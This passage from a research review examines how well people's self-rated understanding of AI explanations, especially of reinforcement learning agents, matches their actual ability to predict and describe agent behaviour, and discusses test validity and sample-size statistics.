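| 55% | 52.5% | 0.21 | Near 0 for most items |

When the explanations were fully correct, people who rated their understanding higher tended to predict the agent better. The relation was moderate at best, even though the test was reliable enough to detect a strong one. With a correlation of 0.4, many people still feel they understand the agent when they don't.

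Baer and colleagues suggest that how correct an explanation is may affect whether ratings track accuracy, and say that this needs replication. The two lowest levels of correctness support the idea only weakly, because most people there were guessing and their scores differed mainly by luck, as with the worst explanations of Ms. Pac-Man. The 85% level is better evidence, because people's scores still differed reliably. But each of the top two groups had only 51 members. If one had a correlation of 0.35 and the other 0.05, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than one time in ten.

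Of the people with fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% and 37% at the two lowest levels. Agreement was rightly lower at those two levels, but still much too high, given that nobody there got more than 15 of the 20 test questions right and the average score was close to guessing.

The five ratings correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.83, but their correlations with accuracy averaged no more than 0.24 across the four levels. People evidently had a consistent overall impression of the explanations, but it mostly reflected something other than how well they could predict.

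### When ratings and accuracy rise together

Some studies of RL agents find that people like the explanation that teaches them the most best. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained agents to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional game. The recipes had odd ingredients, such as lava, so that participants could not rely on knowing how to make coffee. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed.

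In the study, 70 people watched four such failures and had to work out what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's attempt. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly.

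People with these images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. They were more accurate in all four scenarios, from one where an object was moved (86% against 33%) to one where an object the recipe did not need was removed (27% against 3%). They were also significantly more satisfied (p = .004), trusted the agent more (p = .034) and reported a lower workload (p < .001).

This is good evidence that ratings can identify a better explanation, though the comparison is between groups rather than individuals. The higher trust is also hard to count as a success, because the agent, which Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained to be brittle, had failed every time.

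The images may have made it unusually easy for people to judge how much they were learning. A participant could compare a snapshot with the expected scene, see that a table was missing, and tell that the explanation had supplied most of the answer.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study from the same research group, offers some evidence about individuals. In it, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous to the agent, but participants did not know which. The program chose the dangerous shape only after the first prediction, so that everyone began with a wrong answer, and then kept that choice for two more maps.

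After each prediction, participants saw the agent's choice, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. One group saw "experiential" explanations, for example that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer. Another saw a heat map of expected rewards, and the third saw a comparison of the two routes' average Q-values.

Of the people given experiential explanations, 86% got both later predictions right, compared with 67% of those given Q-values, 63% of those given heat maps and 55% of those given no explanation. Guessing would give 25%. The experiential group did significantly better than the group without explanations, but not significantly better than the other two. It also gave the highest average ratings on everything except trust. It rated understandability at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.28 in the Q-value group and 3.00 in the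 heat map group.

The researchers also sorted participants' comments by whether they described the explanation as useful. Of the participants who described it as useful, 89% got both predictions right. This figure is high partly because participants who saw experiential explanations made more of these comments and were more accurate. But the mix of explanation types alone would have produced a figure of only about 76%, so people who found an explanation useful seem to have been more accurate than others who saw the same type.

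Participants also saw the right answer after every prediction and gave their ratings at the end, so someone who had just been right twice had reason to call the explanation useful. The good ratings may have come from participants knowing they had succeeded as much as from good understanding. Towers and colleagues describe no such feedback in their survey, which may be one reason their participants' ratings were less accurate.

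Ratings may also be more accurate for some kinds of understanding than for others. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand matched how well they grasped the information in it. Both were high for a picture of a classifier's decision boundaries and low for a description of its architecture. People could apparently tell whether they had followed the explanation, but working out an agent's goal also requires them to infer something the explanation doesn't state. A sentence about where Ms. Pac-Man will move next is easy to follow, which may be why people rated it highly for understanding although it contained little information about her goal.

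### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate their understanding of far more familiar things than RL agents. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*: people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
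2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of an item lower after trying to explain it than before. The drop was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found this illusion of understanding in children and in experts.

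One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A participant in the tank study might feel they understand the agent because they know it attacks forts. Another is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts interact. Someone who has learned the six types of reward may not notice that they can't say how the tank weighs later rewards against present ones.

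Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure for explainable AI. Their system used a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict how likely a borrower was to default on a loan. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet. Red shading marked details that raised the predicted risk, such as a bad credit history, and blue shading marked those that lowered it. Participants could also load new requests and test invented ones.

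A moderator supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 did the study online by themselves. They rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each stage.

| Stage just completed | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the AI decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
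| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations significantly raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding. Writing an account of the AI significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, where 19 of the 40 people reduced theirs. That group spent an average of 11 minutes writing, compared with less than 7 online, and had explored the explanations for more than twice as long. Chromik and colleagues infer that explaining reveals gaps in understanding only to people who put effort into it. This is plausible, but the moderated group came from a university mailing list and the online group from a crowdsourcing site, so they differed in more than supervision.

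The online participants lost confidence only after seeing their results, when 72 of the 107 lowered their ratings of their own understanding. Their final ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanations. On average, they answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 2.85 in the moderated group and 1.86 expected from guessing. They were more confident in their answers than the moderated group, although their predictions were further from the AI's.

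Participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding in response to their test results, which is different from discovering a gap by trying to explain. The test was also strict. Six of the questions asked for the predicted risk in one of five ranges, and an answer one range off got no credit. The average answer in the moderated group was only about one range away from the correct one, so some people may have lowered their ratings too far. This is hard to judge because a rating of 4 meant that participants thought they understood the relative importance of the features, which does not correspond to any particular test score.

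The study also had no group that rated its understanding repeatedly without explaining anything. Ratings could fall because people grow tired or because being asked again suggests that their first answer was too high. A version for the tank game could include such a group. Participants would watch the agent and rate how well they understood its choice of target. Half would then write out, step by step, how it chooses between a large fort and a small one, while the other half wrote about something unrelated. Everyone would then rate their understanding again, and a larger drop among those who had explained the agent would be evidence of the illusion.

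People may also change the standard by which they rate their own understanding. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave the same rating before and after receiving explanations of an AI system, but said in conversation that they understood it better. They had learned how much there was to know, and judged themselves by a higher standard. This shift could lower ratings even when a person's mental model stays the same or improves. It could also explain why people who have seen no explanation sometimes rate their understanding higher than people who have. *Better Together?* recommends also asking people how much information they think there is, so that researchers can tell a change in knowledge from a change in the standard.

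## Whether the different tests of understanding agree

Tests with right and wrong answers can give results that conflict with each other, as well as with people's ratings. In the tank study, people who saw both explanations described the agent better than people who saw none, but they did not predict its moves better. A researcher who used only the prediction test could have concluded that the explanations did not improve understanding.

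Two tests can agree about explanations, people, or both. They agree about explanations if the groups shown different explanations rank in the same order on each test. They agree about people if, among those who saw the same explanation, the ones who do well on one test also do well on the other. Evidence on whether tests agree about people is hard to find for RL agents. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid and colleagues scored both written descriptions and predictions from the same 69 people, but they do not report whether those who described the agent well also predicted it well. Most of the direct comparisons between tests come from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines.

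### What agreement should look like

Two tests of the same knowledge have *convergent validity* if people who score higher on one tend to score higher on the other. A high correlation alone doesn't show that the tests measure the same knowledge, because fluent writers tend to do better on written tests and attentive people tend to do better on most tests. Researchers therefore also check whether scores correlate less between tests that share a format but concern different knowledge.

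Suppose a researcher tests people on the tank's next action and on its goal, using both multiple-choice questions and written answers. These invented correlations show two possible results:

| Pair of tests | Scores mainly reflect knowledge | Scores mainly reflect skill with the format |
|---|---|---|
| Same knowledge, different formats | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Different knowledge, same format | 0.3 | 0.6 |
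| Different knowledge, different formats | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In *Mental Model Assessments*, Evans, Jentsch and Hitt (2001) had 36 people each use three methods on the same 20 driving terms: rating how related the terms were, drawing a concept map and sorting cards. The average correlation between one person's results on different methods was very low, even lower than the correlation between different people using the same method. A person's card sort therefore tended to look more like another person's card sort than like their own concept map.

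*Measures for explainable AI* cites this experiment as evidence that different methods can converge, although Evans and colleagues found very little convergence.

The test formats may explain part of the result. Suppose someone sorts 20 terms into five groups of four, which puts 30 of the 190 possible pairs together. The same person then draws a concept map that connects all 20 terms with the minimum of 19 links, three within each group and four between groups. The person has been entirely consistent, but 15 of the grouped pairs have no link and four of the linked pairs are in different groups, so the correlation between the two sets of answers is only 0.58.

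Most people know similar things about driving, so strangers' card sorts should look alike. People might agree less about an unfamiliar RL agent.

The order of the tasks also affected the results. For instance, drawing a map may have changed how people then sorted the cards. Evans and colleagues randomly assigned people to all six possible orders, which kept any one order from biasing the averages but left only about six people per order. Researchers who compare several tests of people's understanding of an RL agent also need to vary the order, because an apparent disagreement between tests may otherwise only reflect what people learned from the earlier one.

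### Right predictions from wrong descriptions

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of description and prediction. It assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that rank social media posts, about 50 people to each. Participants saw a feed of political posts in their algorithm's order and tried to work out the rule. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, first as practice with feedback and then without it.

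Participants also described how they thought the algorithm worked. Two of the researchers rated every description from 0 (no real match with the true rule) to 3 (a complete match). Their ratings agreed closely (weighted kappa 0.85).

People whose descriptions completely matched the rule predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, and those with a strong match predicted 90%. People with no match predicted 55% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

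Accurate prediction was a much less reliable sign of an accurate description than the reverse. About 8% of all participants, or roughly 100 people, predicted at least 80% of the pairs correctly although their descriptions had little or no match with the rule. Only 133 people gave a description with a strong or complete match, so even if all of them predicted that well, more than 40% of the accurate predictors had described the rule wrongly or only vaguely.

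Many participants had found a different rule that gave the same answers. On the test posts for the algorithm that ranked by likes, ranking by retweets, replies or views always produced the same order, so someone who thought the algorithm used retweets could answer every question correctly. Ranking by writing quality agreed with ranking by lack of toxicity on 85% of pairs. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm did not use length.

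These descriptions may have accurately reported what the participants believed. The prediction test failed to expose the false beliefs because it paired posts the algorithm ranked very high with posts it ranked very low. Pairs in which one post had more likes and the other more retweets would have distinguished the two beliefs. In the tank game, a researcher would similarly need maps where the largest enemy is not the one with the highest Q-value.

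Some descriptions were also too vague to produce predictions. One participant thought the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but did not say how these combined. More than 50 people described adding features after practice questions contradicted their first, simpler idea. A rubric that gives points for each correct feature could reward a list of features even if its writer had no usable rule.

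The overall relation between description and prediction is partly due to differences between the algorithms. Of the 133 people who gave good descriptions, 125 had seen one of the five algorithms that Popowski and colleagues expected to be easy to predict, such as "most likes" or "most recent". Average prediction accuracy was 85% for those five and 54% for the rest. Because some algorithms were easier both to describe and to predict, the two tests would correlate across all 1,250 people even if they disagreed about people who had seen the same algorithm.

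Both tests also concerned the same rule, since the researchers compared the descriptions with the rule that determined every answer in the prediction test. In the tank study, the rubric and the predictions had much less in common.

### Good performance with a poor account

In *Measuring mental models*, Rowe and Cooke (1995) tested how well four measures of workers' knowledge of complex equipment predicted performance, to help trainers choose a measure. Three predicted performance, and two did so independently, meaning each added information even when the other was known.

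How much a second measure adds depends on its correlation with the first. If two measures correlate with performance at r₁ and r₂ and with each other at r₁₂, the share of the variation in performance that they explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose two tests of understanding each correlate with performance at 0.5, so either one alone explains 25% of the variation in performance. Together they explain 28% if they correlate with each other at 0.8, and 42% if they correlate at 0.2. Two tests that agree poorly can therefore be more useful together than two that agree well, provided both relate to the performance that matters.

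In other studies, performance was less closely related to knowledge. *Measures for explainable AI* cites an experiment by St-Cyr and Burns (2002) in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not do better on a prediction task. It also cites Berry and Broadbent (1988) for the finding that people can control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

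People can choose the right action by remembering what worked before. Someone running a simulated boiler may learn that closing a valve halfway brings the pressure down from a certain level, without knowing why. A person supervising the CoinRun agent could likewise learn to take over whenever the coin is far from the right-hand end. They would step in at the right times but might be unable to say that the agent is heading for the end of the level.

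Explanations can also help people check a system's answers and perform better without helping them predict those answers. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people worked with a system that recognises activities in videos. The groups differed in whether they saw explanations and in how truthful these were. More truthful explanations helped people assess the system's results and improved their performance, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted its answers (p ≈ .53).

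This is only moderate evidence that the two measures disagree. The analysis covered 118 people, about 39 per group, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in prediction. Finding a significant effect on one measure but not the other also does not show that the effects differ. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the two effects directly.

### Checking a test against known differences

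A researcher can also check a test without comparing it to another, by giving it to people who should score differently. Kellogg and Breen (1987), in *Evaluating user and system models*, expected experienced users' mental models to match a system more closely than less experienced users' would. For an RL agent, the experienced group could be people who have watched it play hundreds of games. If newcomers score just as well, the test is probably measuring common sense.

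Experienced people may also score higher for the wrong reason, such as knowing the vocabulary. Random assignment avoids this. A researcher could tell half of a group of newcomers that the tank ignores enemy tanks when it has another enemy to attack, and tell the other half something irrelevant. If the prediction test is good, the first half should score higher on maps with an enemy tank, and both halves should score about the same on other maps.

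Another check is for researchers to plant a fault, so that they know the correct diagnosis. Singh and colleagues came close to this when they made their coffee-making agent fail, but they did so by changing its surroundings rather than its policy. When they blocked an object that the recipe needed, 62% of people with explanatory images identified the problem, compared with 27% of those without. When they removed such an object, the figures were 84% and 42%. The information in the images clearly affected people's answers.

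A researcher could plant a fault in the policy by training a second tank without any penalty for harming friends. Some people would watch the normal tank and others the faulty one, and everyone would describe what they saw. If the two groups' descriptions were alike, people would be describing what they expect of any tank. The comparison would also show whether a rubric gives points for statements that are true of one agent and false of the other.

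Testing participants on situations they haven't seen helps show whether they have learned a general rule or only remember particular moves. Madumal and colleagues included new behaviour in half of their StarCraft tasks for this reason. The new situations have to be ones where plausible beliefs about the agent lead to different answers. More CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would be new to participants, but would not separate those who think the agent's goal is the coin from those who think its goal is to reach the end.

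Retesting shows how stable the scores are. The second test should use different questions of similar difficulty, since people may remember their earlier answers. A low correlation between the two tests can mean that the test is noisy or that people's mental models, which Norman found to be unstable, have changed. To distinguish these, researchers could retest some participants after ten minutes and others after a week. Noise would lower both correlations, while forgetting would mainly lower the one after a week.

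### A faulty test or different knowledge

When two tests disagree, one may be faulty. For example, its questions may be too easy or its rubric may reward false beliefs. Both tests may also work but measure different kinds of knowledge. *Comparing the Effects of Conceptualization* (1999), which concerns decision-makers' mental models of organisations, argues that different kinds of knowledge call for different methods. Its example is strategic knowledge, which people develop through practice and partly hold as rules of thumb.

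Reliability is the easiest thing to check. If two tests correlate at 0.3 and both have a reliability of 0.8, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation only to about 0.38, which suggests that they measure largely different things. If their reliabilities are instead 0.35 and 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.80, and the apparent disagreement is mostly noise.

In Rowe and Cooke's study, different tests predicted performance independently, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the tests measure different knowledge. Two noisy tests of the same knowledge can each improve the prediction because their errors partly cancel out. If two such tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and with performance, using both raises the explained variation in performance from 25% to 33%.

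An experiment that tries to change one kind of knowledge at a time would be more convincing. For example, one group could read that the tank weighs future points against present ones, while another practises predicting its moves with feedback.

| Preparation | Description score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Reading about the decision process | 70% | 51% |
| Practising predictions | 41% | 70% |

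Scores on each test change with one kind of preparation, so neither test measures only noise, and the two probably measure different knowledge. If neither reading nor practice changed the prediction score, the researcher should suspect the prediction test. It might use states where the agent values its top actions almost equally, which nobody could learn to predict.

Researchers can also check whether different methods predict success at different tasks. *Structural vs. Functional Causal Models for Robotic Planning* (Kim, 2025) compares three ways of eliciting people's causal models of physical systems and examines performance in assembly and troubleshooting. If one method best predicted assembly and another best predicted troubleshooting, they would probably be measuring different knowledge, but if the same method were best for both, the others might just be worse tests.

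For reward functions, the evidence suggests that different tests measure different kinds of knowledge. Sanneman and Shah's factor analysis separated knowing an agent's priorities from knowing its policy.

The tank study is inconclusive because both of its tests had faults. People could earn most of the rubric's points through common sense, and at some decisions nobody predicted better than chance. These faults could explain why the description and prediction results differed, even if the two abilities are closely related.

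### Using performance as a substitute

*Measures for explainable AI* proposes checking a performance test against detailed accounts from 10 to 12 people and, if the two agree, using only the test afterwards to save the labour of coding such accounts.

A correlation from so few people is very imprecise. To calculate a 95% interval, the researcher first converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

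which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n people. With r = 0.5 and n = 12, z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.333. The interval for z therefore runs from −0.10 to 1.20. Converting the two ends back gives correlations from −0.10 to 0.83.

| Number of people | 95% interval when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
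| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

At the top of the interval for 12 people, about 81% of those in the top half for performance would also be in the top half for understanding. At the bottom, the figure would be 47%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. We therefore can't tell from this result whether performance is an excellent substitute for a test of understanding or a useless one.

Requiring a significant correlation does not solve the problem. With 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, only about 15% of studies this size will find a significant positive correlation, and those that do will overestimate it by a factor of nearly two or more.

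The review itself treats the link between performance and mental models as an assumption that needs testing, and suggests comparing the best performers with the worst. This is a good way to find out which beliefs distinguish the two groups, but leaving out the people in the middle inflates the correlation. If a researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.62.

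A large sample would give a precise estimate of the correlation between prediction and other tests of understanding, but prediction could still fail as a substitute for those tests when the explanation changes. Suppose that, without explanations, people who understand the board-game agent predict its moves better. If the researcher then adds a list of likely moves, like the one in Hamid and colleagues' study, people can copy from it and predict better without understanding the agent any better. A researcher who tests only prediction would then wrongly conclude that the list improved their mental models.

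The researcher therefore has to validate the substitute separately for each kind of explanation. In a study with four groups, 12 detailed accounts would give only three per group. A safer way to save labour in each new study is to test everyone's performance but code only a random subset of each group's descriptions. With 30 descriptions per group, the researcher could at least notice if prediction improved greatly but description did not.
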